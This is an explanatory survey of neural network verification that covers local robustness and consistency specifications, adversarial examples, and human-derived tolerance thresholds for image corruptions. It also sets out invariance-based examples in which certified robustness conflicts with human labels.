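# Verifying Trained Models Against Invariance and Consistency Properties of Human Decisions

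## Background: trained models, human judgement and formal checks

Researchers in neural network verification, a field of computer science, try to establish whether a trained model obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers, including inputs the model has never been given. A trained model's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from instructions that somebody wrote, as in ordinary software. Many of the rules come from the way people decide. For example, a driver still recognises a stop sign when the light dims a little, a careful loan officer gives two near-identical applications the same answer, and hardly anyone steers towards an obstacle in plain view. Researchers write such regularities as a specification, a precise statement of which outputs a model may give for which inputs, and then check a particular model against it.

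### How a classifier reaches a decision

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a score for each class. Its decision, written class(x), is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the decision holds as long as the margin is positive.

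The network computes its scores through a stack of layers. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods that guarantee robustness, describes the standard form, the feed-forward ReLU network. Each layer takes the list of values z from the layer before it, multiplies it by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which gives Wz + b. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The weights and constants are set during training and don't change afterwards, so the trained network is a fixed mathematical function.

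*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) contains an example network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and has two hidden layers of three values each, with all constants set to zero. For the input (0, 1), the first layer's weights produce (1, −2, 1), which ReLU changes to (1, 0, 1). The second layer's weights then produce (3, −2, 8), which ReLU changes to (3, 0, 8). The survey gives no weights for the output layer, so suppose that class 1's score is the third value and class 2's score is twice the first. Class 1 then wins by 8 to 6, a margin of 2.

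Raising the first input from 0 to 0.1 changes the last hidden layer to (3.7, 0, 6.7) and the scores to 6.7 and 7.4, so class 2 wins. Within 0.1 of the original input, no ReLU switches on or off, so the margin follows a single linear formula, 2x₂ − 27x₁. If each input can change by at most ε, the margin is smallest at x₁ = ε and x₂ = 1 − ε, where it equals 2 − 29ε. This is positive for every ε below 2/29, or about 0.069, which proves that class 1 wins for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the formula breaks into a vast number of linear pieces, and the proof needs specialised algorithms.

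### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Computer scientists call this functional correctness, meaning that the program implements a known mathematical function. Such a proof requires a definition to compare the program with, and Albarghouthi points out that people turn to deep learning for tasks like detecting pedestrians because they cannot define those tasks mathematically.

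In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. Seshia asks in his slides, "How do you specify 'a car'?" One alternative is to specify the system that contains the network. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues require that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to every obstacle exceeds a safe minimum. This requirement is precise, but it does not define what the network should output for a given photograph. It mainly helps engineers decide where to look for dangerous failures.

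Another approach uses people as the reference. The survey by Huang and colleagues defines an error as any legitimate input on which the network's top class differs from that of a "human decision oracle", a function that stands for the label a person would give. This definition is complete, but it can't be checked in full because nobody can show a person every possible image. Researchers therefore keep only a part of the oracle that they can write down, usually the condition that a person would give the same label to x and to everything very close to x. This partial specification doesn't define a pedestrian. It requires only that if people see one in a photograph, the network must give near-copies the same label it gives the original. The survey also sets aside mistakes in the human labels, treating them as error that no classifier could remove. This simplifies the mathematics but is less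 helpful where people contradict one another.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), engineers first tried to verify neural networks in the early 2000s, mostly for aircraft systems. A finding about image classifiers made the subject as urgent as it is now.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a chosen wrong class. An exact search was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong class, adjusting the weight until the decision flipped. The method succeeded on every sample they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of examples,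 AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

Their comparison of deliberately chosen changes with random noise matters most for verification. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Deliberately chosen changes with an average distortion of 0.065 made it misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1, about one and a half times as large, produced no errors, and noise of size 0.3 made it misclassify only 4.3% of the images. A test with mildly noisy digits would therefore have made the network look stable. A separately trained network, with hidden layers of 100 units, also misclassified about 20% of the same altered digits.

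Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations had pointed to overfitting or nonlinearity. The toy network above illustrates the linear effect, since its margin falls by 27 units for each unit of x₁. The weakness persists despite many proposed defences. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, still call the problem unresolved, and research on it continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

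Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, turned the discovery into something a program could check. They treat a classifier as an approximation of the function by which people label images. They define a single decision as safe if the class stays the same throughout a region around the image under a chosen family of changes, such as scratches or a shift in camera angle. They explicitly assume that a person would give everything in the region the same label. Their tool searches a discretised version of the region exhaustively, so it either finds a misclassification or rules one out for the changes considered.

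The tool does not check the assumption. The user chooses the region, and a proof's relevance to human judgement depends on that choice. Experiments on human perception can inform it. The definition also applies to one decision at a time and does not give an error rate over the inputs the network will receive in use.

### Three properties

Invariance under small changes is the property that researchers have studied most. For a fixed input x it reads:

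for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x)

The double bars denote the size of a change, and ε is the largest change allowed. For images, the size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The altered inputs x′ within this limit form the perturbation set. A network that satisfies the line above is locally robust at x, which means it makes the same decision for every input in the set as it does for x. In terms of scores, the smallest margin of the original class over the set must be positive.

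Local robustness does not imply accuracy. A network that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust, so Li and colleagues include the correct label in their version of the property. Small differences in wording can also change the property. The formula in the survey by Huang and colleagues requires that for every input in the region there is a label with the highest score, which is true of any network. The accompanying text has the quantifiers in the intended order, with one label that scores highest on every input. Cordeiro and colleagues instead require that the scores change by no more than a small amount δ. If the margin at x is smaller than δ, the class can change without violating this requirement.

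Consistency is a condition on pairs of inputs. In its simplest form it requires like cases to receive like decisions:

for all x₁, x₂ with x₁ ∼ x₂: class(x₁) = class(x₂)

Here ∼ stands for whatever similarity is relevant, and the condition on the outputs can be something other than equality. In an example from Seshia and colleagues, two loan applicants differ only in income, and if the lower earner gets the loan, the higher earner should get it too. It takes two decisions to violate a rule of this kind, so it is called a pair property or, in the technical literature, a 2-safety property, which is a type of hyperproperty. Global robustness and individual fairness both take this form. Local robustness does not, because its reference input is fixed in advance and a single bad x′ refutes it.

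The absence of obvious errors is the easiest of the three to write:

for all x in R: class(x) ≠ y

R is a region of inputs, and y is an output that no competent person would choose in that region. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot that must not move right when there is an obstacle on its right. To write such a rule, people only have to agree that one action is wrong, even if they don't know the best action for each situation. They also have to describe the region in terms of the network's inputs, which is easy when the inputs are distances and angles but much harder when they are pixels.

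### Testing, statistical certification and proof

There are three kinds of evidence that a model meets a specification, and each supports a different claim. A test runs the model on selected inputs. If every test passes, we can say that the model behaved correctly on those inputs, and perhaps that a particular search for failures found none. The MNIST result above shows how weak this evidence can be. A failed test is far more informative because it proves that the model does not meet the specification. It provides a counterexample, a concrete input or pair of inputs on which the model violates the specification, and anyone can confirm it by running the model again.

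A proof covers every input in the perturbation set, so it rules out counterexamples there, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Statistical certification also covers the whole set, but with a small risk of error from the procedure's random sampling. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the procedure must refuse to certify a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − α, where α might be 0.1%. The certified claim is that all the altered images keep their label, not just 99.9% of them. The 0.1% is the maximum chance that the procedure wrongly certifies a non-robust input.

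Attacks also give an upper bound on the share of robust inputs, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images correctly, attacks flip 300 of them, and a verifier proves 500 robust. The robust share then lies between 50% and 70%, with the remaining 200 images unresolved.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, and *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes the usual result as a "don't know" state, where the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it.

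The toy network can produce this outcome when ε is 0.06. The exact margin never falls below 0.26, so class 1 always scores higher. A quicker method might bound the two scores separately and find that class 1 scores at least 6.74 and class 2 at most 6.84. Because these bounds overlap, the method cannot prove that class 1 always scores higher. The two extremes occur at different inputs, but the separate bounds do not capture this. Li and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which complete methods do not scale to networks of common size and faster ones are often too loose to prove much.

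Soundness is a claim about an algorithm, and the program that implements it may have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of test problems built to expose such bugs. Every property in the set is false, and some of the counterexamples are planted where standard search methods have trouble finding them, so a verifier that reports a proof probably contains an error. A proof can also be correct for the full-precision model that a verifier analyses but not hold for the deployed version. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between the two.

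### Checking behaviour and explaining it

All of these checks concern what a model does. Albarghouthi notes that such properties constrain the relation between inputs and outputs but leave open how the network arrives at an answer. Even if a verifier reads every weight, its result describes only the model's behaviour. A network could be proved locally robust while recognising cows by the grass around them, since tiny pixel changes do not remove the grass.

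Interpretability researchers instead try to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a network gave a particular output. The survey by Huang and colleagues treats certification and explanation as separate ingredients of trust, with certification needed before a product is released and explanation whenever its behaviour needs investigating. A robustness claim is true or false of the network, whereas the survey counts an explanation as valid when human users rank it highly enough.

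The two can still work together. *FAME* uses a verifier to test whether a proposed explanation of a decision is sufficient, by searching for a permitted change to the input that would show it is not. If no such change exists, the explanation is sufficient, whether or not people find it convincing.

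## Turning measured human tolerance into a requirement

Researchers usually choose the region for a local robustness claim themselves, but Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured it in experiments with people. They required that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's. They showed altered photographs to about 2,000 people, estimated how much alteration people tolerate, and checked whether 13 image classifiers tolerate as much.

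The alterations are much larger than the near-invisible ones in most robustness research. The paper's examples include cars seen through frost, heavy blur or strong noise. People recognise the cars easily, but ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, missed three of the eight altered cars.

### Measuring the change a person sees

The settings of an image-editing function are a poor guide to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph can reveal the object in it, while the same setting can wash out a photograph that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore express tolerance as visual change, written Δv, which they compute from two existing image-quality scores. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when a person would not notice the change. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. It equals 1 when the altered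 image is as good as the original and exceeds 1 when the change improves it. For an original x and an altered version x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

One of the example cars, with altered brightness, has a visual change of 0.507, and another, with heavy defocus blur, has 0.985. Hu and colleagues chose VIF because earlier research had found it matched human opinion better than other quality scores. But VIF is a formula that only predicts opinion, and it applies only to changes that amount to local fading of the image plus added noise.

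To choose the alterations, the researchers began with a published checklist of computer vision hazards. Of its 1,470 entries, they kept the 954 that an image transformation could represent. Two software libraries supplied 50 transformations, of which 45 matched a hazard and 31 could also vary continuously. The experiment used eight of them, each for a different hazard: colour shift (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

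### Two requirements, with and without true labels

Correctness-preservation concerns accuracy. If t_c is the largest visual change at which people's accuracy holds up, the model f must satisfy:

accuracy of f on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy of f on the originals

Checking this requires the true label of every test image. Prediction-preservation does not, because it compares the model only with itself. Let s be the share of image pairs in which the model gives the original and its altered version the same label, and let t_p be the largest visual change at which people's answers hold up in the same sense. The requirement is:

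s over pairs with Δv ≤ t_p ≥ s over pairs with Δv ≤ v₀

Here v₀ is a very small visual change. Hu and colleagues use the least altered pairs as the baseline because an unaltered image always matches itself, so a baseline of originals would require perfect agreement.

Three photographs and six brightness-altered copies illustrate both requirements. ResNet50 labels one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. It gives the same label as the original to all three of the least altered copies (100%), but to only five of the six copies overall (83%), so it violates prediction-preservation.

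In this example, a model that is wrong two times out of three passes the accuracy requirement. The human data determine the range of alterations tested, but the model has to match its own performance on unaltered images. Both requirements are also averages. A model that kept its label throughout the tolerated range of every photograph would satisfy prediction-preservation, since s would equal 1, but a model can also satisfy it while changing its decision on some photographs.

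### What about 2,000 people tolerated

The participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not car". A burst of visual noise followed each image to limit feedback processing in the brain. The time limit makes the comparison with a network fairer, but the measured tolerance is probably lower than that of a driver, who can keep looking.

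For each of the eight transformations, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Five people labelled each image, which produced 40,000 answers for altered images and 40,000 for originals. The researchers applied the same time limit to the originals because people also make mistakes on unaltered images when they see them so briefly. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so memory of one version could not influence the answer for the other. As a result, the human figures for prediction-preservation compare different people's answers and include ordinary disagreement between them.

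To estimate a threshold, they grouped the pairs into equal-width intervals of visual change and calculated human accuracy in each. They smoothed the results into a curve and used a one-sided binomial test to find where accuracy falls significantly below its level on the originals. They applied the same procedure to agreement to get the threshold for prediction-preservation. As printed, the rule selects the first interval with a p-value of at least 0.05, but a significant drop normally means a p-value below 0.05. Anyone who repeats the estimate should check the public code to see which rule produced the published values.

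The resulting thresholds are below. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small, low-resolution images, on which Hu and colleagues tested only four transformations.

| Transformation | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
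| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet, a model's accuracy must not fall when the visual change is at most 0.84, and its agreement with its own earlier labels must not fall when the change is at most 0.91. The thresholds differ considerably between transformations, so a single limit on visual change would be too strict for colour jitter or too lenient for blur. They also differ between datasets. Hu and colleagues accept that each threshold applies only to one task and one kind of image, so a new kind of image needs a new experiment.

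They argue that the thresholds can be reused for images of the same kind. When they re-estimated the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, the confidence intervals overlapped those from the full data. This is modest evidence, since each subset is part of the full data.

Another weakness is that the threshold depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose people are 95% accurate on the originals. With 100 answers in an interval, the test detects a drop only if accuracy there is 90% or lower, but with 1,000 answers it can detect a drop to about 94%. A smaller experiment therefore tends to miss the early decline and give a wider tolerance, which makes the requirement on the model stricter. It would be better justified to decide in advance how large a drop in human accuracy matters and collect enough answers to detect it.

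### Checking a model against the thresholds

To check a model, Hu and colleagues repeatedly sample photographs, alter them at random within the tolerated range, and run the model on both versions. The gap is the model's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the altered images. The model passes with 95% confidence if:

estimated gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

The test for ResNet50 and Gaussian noise used 200 batches of 50 images. The estimated gap was 0.0045, just under half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The left-hand side is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, which is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the left-hand side is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

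Failing means only that the test did not show compliance. To show a violation with the same confidence, the gap would have to stay positive after subtracting the margin of error, but 0.0045 − 0.0100 is negative. By this calculation, the data are compatible both with a model that meets the requirement and with one that falls slightly short.

In this case the test was also nearly impossible to pass. ResNet50 classified 99.53% of the original images correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, its accuracy on the noisy images would have had to be one percentage point higher, which is above 100%. Larger batches would reduce the standard deviation and make a pass possible.

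None of the 13 models met the requirements at 95% confidence. Given how the test works, the gap sizes are more informative than the verdicts. The ImageNet models came close, losing about half a percentage point of accuracy or less, and a few had slightly negative gaps for prediction-preservation. The gaps were larger on CIFAR-10, where one model, RLAT, fell from 99.36% to 91.33% under contrast changes that people tolerate.

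Testing the second requirement also revealed problems that the accuracy results did not show. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model had the second-smallest accuracy gap of the seven models but the largest prediction-preservation gap. It kept the same label for 93.65% of the altered images, compared with 99.9% of the least altered ones.

These results all come from sampling, so they prove nothing about any particular photograph. Even if a model passed, that would show only that it meets the requirement on average over randomly drawn images and settings.

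### Comparing models with people's own accuracy

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dealt with one of these weaknesses by making human accuracy the standard. They collected answers from 7,718 people for 14 kinds of image corruption, again with 200 milliseconds of viewing but with 16 categories to choose from. They then plotted accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1, for people and for 21 networks, and compared the curves along their whole length. Their main index is:

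1 − (average amount by which people lead the model) / (people's average accuracy)

Both averages give every level of visual change equal weight, and levels where the model is more accurate than people count as zero. The index equals 1 if the model is never less accurate than people. For glass blur, a standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 0.468 and an index of 0.569, which implies that people averaged about 0.82. After brief retraining on images altered across the full range, its average accuracy rose to 0.647 and its index to 0.770.

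No network matched human accuracy over the full range, although the comparison covers models available by early 2024 and may not describe current ones. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks outperformed people once visual change exceeded 0.85, where people could recognise little. A human threshold is therefore a reasonable minimum, but engineers have no reason to treat it as a maximum.

Shen and colleagues also found that four types of noise affected people so similarly that the differences were not statistically significant, and that the same was true of five types of blur. One set of human answers can therefore cover each group, so fewer experiments with people are needed. Models still need a separate test for each type, because most of them performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

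### Object detection and railways

A self-driving car has to find objects as well as name them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the approach to object detection by splitting the task in two. The detector first locates an object and then classifies what it has located, and the precision of the whole is the product:

precision of detection = precision of location × precision of classification, given the location

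Researchers can then measure human tolerance for each part separately and give the model a requirement for each. If neither factor falls when the image changes, their product cannot fall, so a detector that meets both requirements also meets the combined one. *Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement with the full proof, adds that the parts usually have different thresholds, and that good average performance up to the larger threshold does not guarantee it up to the smaller. Each part must therefore also meet its requirement at the smaller threshold, which becomes the threshold for the whole task.

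The implication holds in only one direction. Suppose a detector's precision is 0.90 for location and 0.80 for classification, which gives 0.72 overall. If frost changes these to 0.88 and 0.85, overall precision rises to about 0.75 even though location precision falls. The separate figures can also distinguish models with the same overall score. In *DecompoVision*, two detectors each scored 0.39 overall for finding people. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far each requirement was met, one scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The human data behind this extension cover fewer transformations than the data for classification. *Human Experiment*, another supplement, reports results for only frost and brightness.

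EU Regulation 402/2013 lets a manufacturer justify a new rail system's risk by comparing it with a similar system already proven in use, and a human driver can count as such a system, according to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025). To supply figures for this comparison, the paper describes 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, which appeared about 800 metres ahead in high or low contrast. The dataset records reaction time and distance to the cube.

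Tagiew and Balaji do not set a target, and the data are not yet sufficient for a complete one. The cleaned dataset omits how often drivers missed a cube, so it can support a requirement on how quickly a system reacts but not on how often it may fail to react. Human performance may also be a low standard here, and a regulator might reasonably require a machine to do better. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident records from one European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions.

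Other recent work supplies only one side of the comparison. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) measures how accurately and quickly 165 people recognise partly hidden objects, which could be the basis for a requirement. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for the intensity of bad weather at which detectors become unreliable. That threshold is based on the machine's performance, so it can help an operator decide when to switch the system off, but it does not establish how much bad weather the system should handle.

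### From a tolerance to a perturbation set

A verifier needs a condition that covers every altered version of an image. Let T(x, c) be the photograph x altered with setting c, such as a brightness level, and let t be the tolerated visual change. The strict version of the human-based rule is:

for all c with Δv(x, T(x, c)) ≤ t: class(T(x, c)) = class(x)

This strict rule is local robustness with a different perturbation set, and it requires more than the measurements of Hu and colleagues can justify. Their threshold describes people's average performance. At a visual change of 0.8, people may still recognise most frosted cars but not a few others, and the rule would require the model to keep its decision on those too. A cautious engineer would choose a smaller t, or ask people about the photographs in the specification. Five answers per image are too few to determine whether people can reliably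 recognise a particular image.

The set also has to be in a form that verification software accepts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual format in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where the user supplies a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The input condition is typically one or more boxes, each giving a lower and an upper limit for every input. The two conditions together describe a counterexample, and the verifier proves the property by showing that none exists.

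Visual change doesn't fit this format easily, because VIF is a complicated function of the whole image. A practical alternative is to translate the tolerance into a range of settings for each photograph, for example by computing Δv at many brightness levels and keeping those where Δv is below t. The verifier then receives only the range, and its proof covers every setting in it, but whether the range matches human tolerance depends on the sampled levels.

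Dimming shows why a range of settings is better than a limit on each pixel. The toy network from the background section gives the input (0, 1) scores of 8 for class 1 and 6 for class 2. If we dim the image by multiplying both inputs by λ, every value in the network shrinks in proportion because all its constants are zero, so the scores become 8λ and 6λ and the margin is 2λ. The margin is at least 1 for every λ between 0.5 and 1, which proves that dimming the image by up to half does not change the decision. To include this dimming, a uniform pixel limit would have to be at least ε = 0.5. The inputs within that limit also include (0.1, 1), which is not a dimmed version of (0, 1). The network assigns it to class 2, so the robustness claim would be false.

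For a real classifier, an engineer can add a new first layer that takes λ as its only input and passes the dimmed photograph to the network. The verifier then searches a one-dimensional range instead of a box with thousands of dimensions. Much the same method works for adding a constant to every pixel, as long as the layer also keeps pixel values within their limits.

Rotation is harder because each pixel in the rotated image takes its value from a mixture of neighbouring pixels in the original, and both the neighbours and the proportions change with the angle. One approach is to encode these calculations directly. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language introduced for the 2026 competition, can express nonlinear operations, and the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, supports trigonometric functions. Another approach is to divide the range of angles into short intervals and calculate the lowest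 and highest value each pixel can take in each interval. Each interval then gives an ordinary box, and proving the property for every box proves it for every angle in the range.

The angle intervals have to be short. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels per degree of rotation, so at a sharp black-and-white edge, one degree can change a pixel by about 44 of its 255 brightness steps. Each box also contains many images that are not rotations of the original, and a verifier may fail because of them. The human limit for rotation also has to be measured separately, because Shen and colleagues restrict their visual-change measure, Δv, to pixel-level corruption and exclude geometric changes. Researchers could run a similar experiment using the angle in degrees instead of Δv.

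Some changes, such as snowfall or a different time of day, have no simple formula. Researchers can instead train a generative model G, a second network that takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered photograph. If z controls the amount and pattern of snow, the perturbation set consists of all images G(x, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ r. Researchers then connect G to the classifier to form one larger network, and give the verifier limits on z instead of on pixels.

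The proof then covers only the images G can produce. If G never learned to draw snow on a camera lens, the proof does not cover that case. If G sometimes erases a pedestrian, the specification wrongly requires the classifier to keep reporting one. Researchers can test for the first problem by searching for values of z that reproduce real snow photographs kept out of G's training. For the second, they can show people images generated with increasing r and stop where recognition begins to fail.

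## Where small distances and human perception disagree

Most proofs of local robustness use a perturbation set with a fixed limit ε on the change to any pixel. This choice assumes that nobody would relabel an image because of so small a change. Researchers seldom test the assumption as Hu and colleagues did with their human thresholds, and it can fail because the set can contain small changes that turn one object into another. The set also leaves out large pixel changes that people ignore.

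### Harmless changes that move pixels a long way

Suppose a 5 × 5 pixel image shows a 1 as a vertical white bar (value 1) in the middle column on a black background (value 0). If the bar moves one column to the right, everyone still reads a 1. If the bar stays in place and two white pixels appear to the left of its top end, the figure becomes a crude 7. The last row of the table shows a fainter 7, in which the two new pixels have brightness 0.4 and the bar dims to 0.6.

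| Change to the 1 | A person reads | Pixels changed | Euclidean distance | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one column | 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.0 |
| Add two white pixels | 7 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Add two grey pixels, dim the bar | 7, faintly | 7 | 1.06 | 0.4 |

By all three measures, the faint 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1. A pixel limit would have to be ε = 1 to include the shifted 1, and that limit would also include every other possible image.

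The same is true of photographs. Dimming a photograph by half changes a white pixel by 0.5, about 16 times the common limit of 8/255. One degree of rotation can change a pixel at a sharp edge by more than five times that limit.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares distances between real handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under three measures (the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes and the Euclidean distance), some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The closest pair by pixel count differed in only 63 of 784 pixels. Measuring the largest change to any pixel works better on this comparison, because two different digits nearly always have a pixel that differs by almost the full brightness range. This is one reason researchers prefer that measure, but the faint 7 shows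 that it can still fail on deliberately constructed images.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines a distance as aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. The paper proves that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance, one could classify every image correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. A perfect classifier also provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise. So nobody can first find an aligned distance and then use it to train or check the classifier, and any practical distance will be wrong for some images.

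### Networks that ignore what people look at

Ordinary adversarial examples show that networks react to changes that don't matter to people. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) investigates the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which a network fails to react to changes that matter a great deal to people.

The researchers built a network that can also run backwards. It converts an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, without losing information, and classifies the image using only the first 1,000, which are its class scores. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network was reasonably accurate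 by the standards of the time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 28.7% for VGG19, a well-known classifier. The researchers found the same weakness when they searched for similar images with ResNet-152, a conventional network.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective. Once a network uses enough evidence to predict the label, using the rest does not improve its score on that objective. To fix this, they add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that prediction impossible.

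These images can differ from the original by any amount, so they don't conflict with a robustness proof for a small ε. Tramèr and colleagues study the cases that do. An invariance-based adversarial example, in their bounded version, is an altered image x* for which:

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x*) = class(x), and people give x* a different label from x

People must also still recognise x* as a member of some class, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

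*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses a simple classifier that shows how robustness can produce such errors. The classifier turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a network. On a purely black-and-white digit, changing pixels by less than 0.5 has no effect, so the classifier is provably robust for every ε below 0.5. But the same step turns the faint 7 from the table back into the original 1, because the grey pixels at 0.4 become black and the bar at 0.6 becomes white. The network therefore receives the same input for both digits and gives them the same label.

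### A provably robust classifier that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this also happens with trained classifiers. They used MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models had become robust to large pixel changes.

Their program took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar digit with a different label. To find closer matches, it rotated the candidates by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, and also sheared and resized them. It then changed the test digit to look as much like the best match as the limit ε allowed. The program made 100 images at each limit without using any particular classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

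Forty people labelled the altered images, which were mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted an image as relabelled if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit.

| How the images were made | Largest pixel change | Relabelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

People had no such trouble with the unaltered digits. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

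The researchers then tested a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained for provable robustness. Its certified accuracy was 87% at ε = 0.4, which means that for 87% of test digits, it provably gives the original digit's label after any change within that limit. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

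The proof correctly shows that the classifier's label stays the same, and the classifier is wrong because the label should have changed. The handmade images are a demanding test because somebody designed them to look like other digits, and they are little evidence of how often such images would occur in use. But a robustness proof is supposed to hold for deliberately chosen changes too.

Defences without a proof have the same fault. On images that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the new labels 51% of the time at a limit of 0.4 and 33% at 0.3. Binary-ABS, a defence that resists many ordinary attacks at those limits, matched them 8% of the time at 0.4 and 0% at 0.3. These percentages come from few images, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended one.

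### Why a larger certified radius can make a model worse

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that leads people to give x a different label. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the perturbation set contains at least one image that people label differently from x. A network that is correct at x and locally robust over the whole set must misclassify that image. The certificate then proves that the network makes an error, although the usual score counts it as a success.

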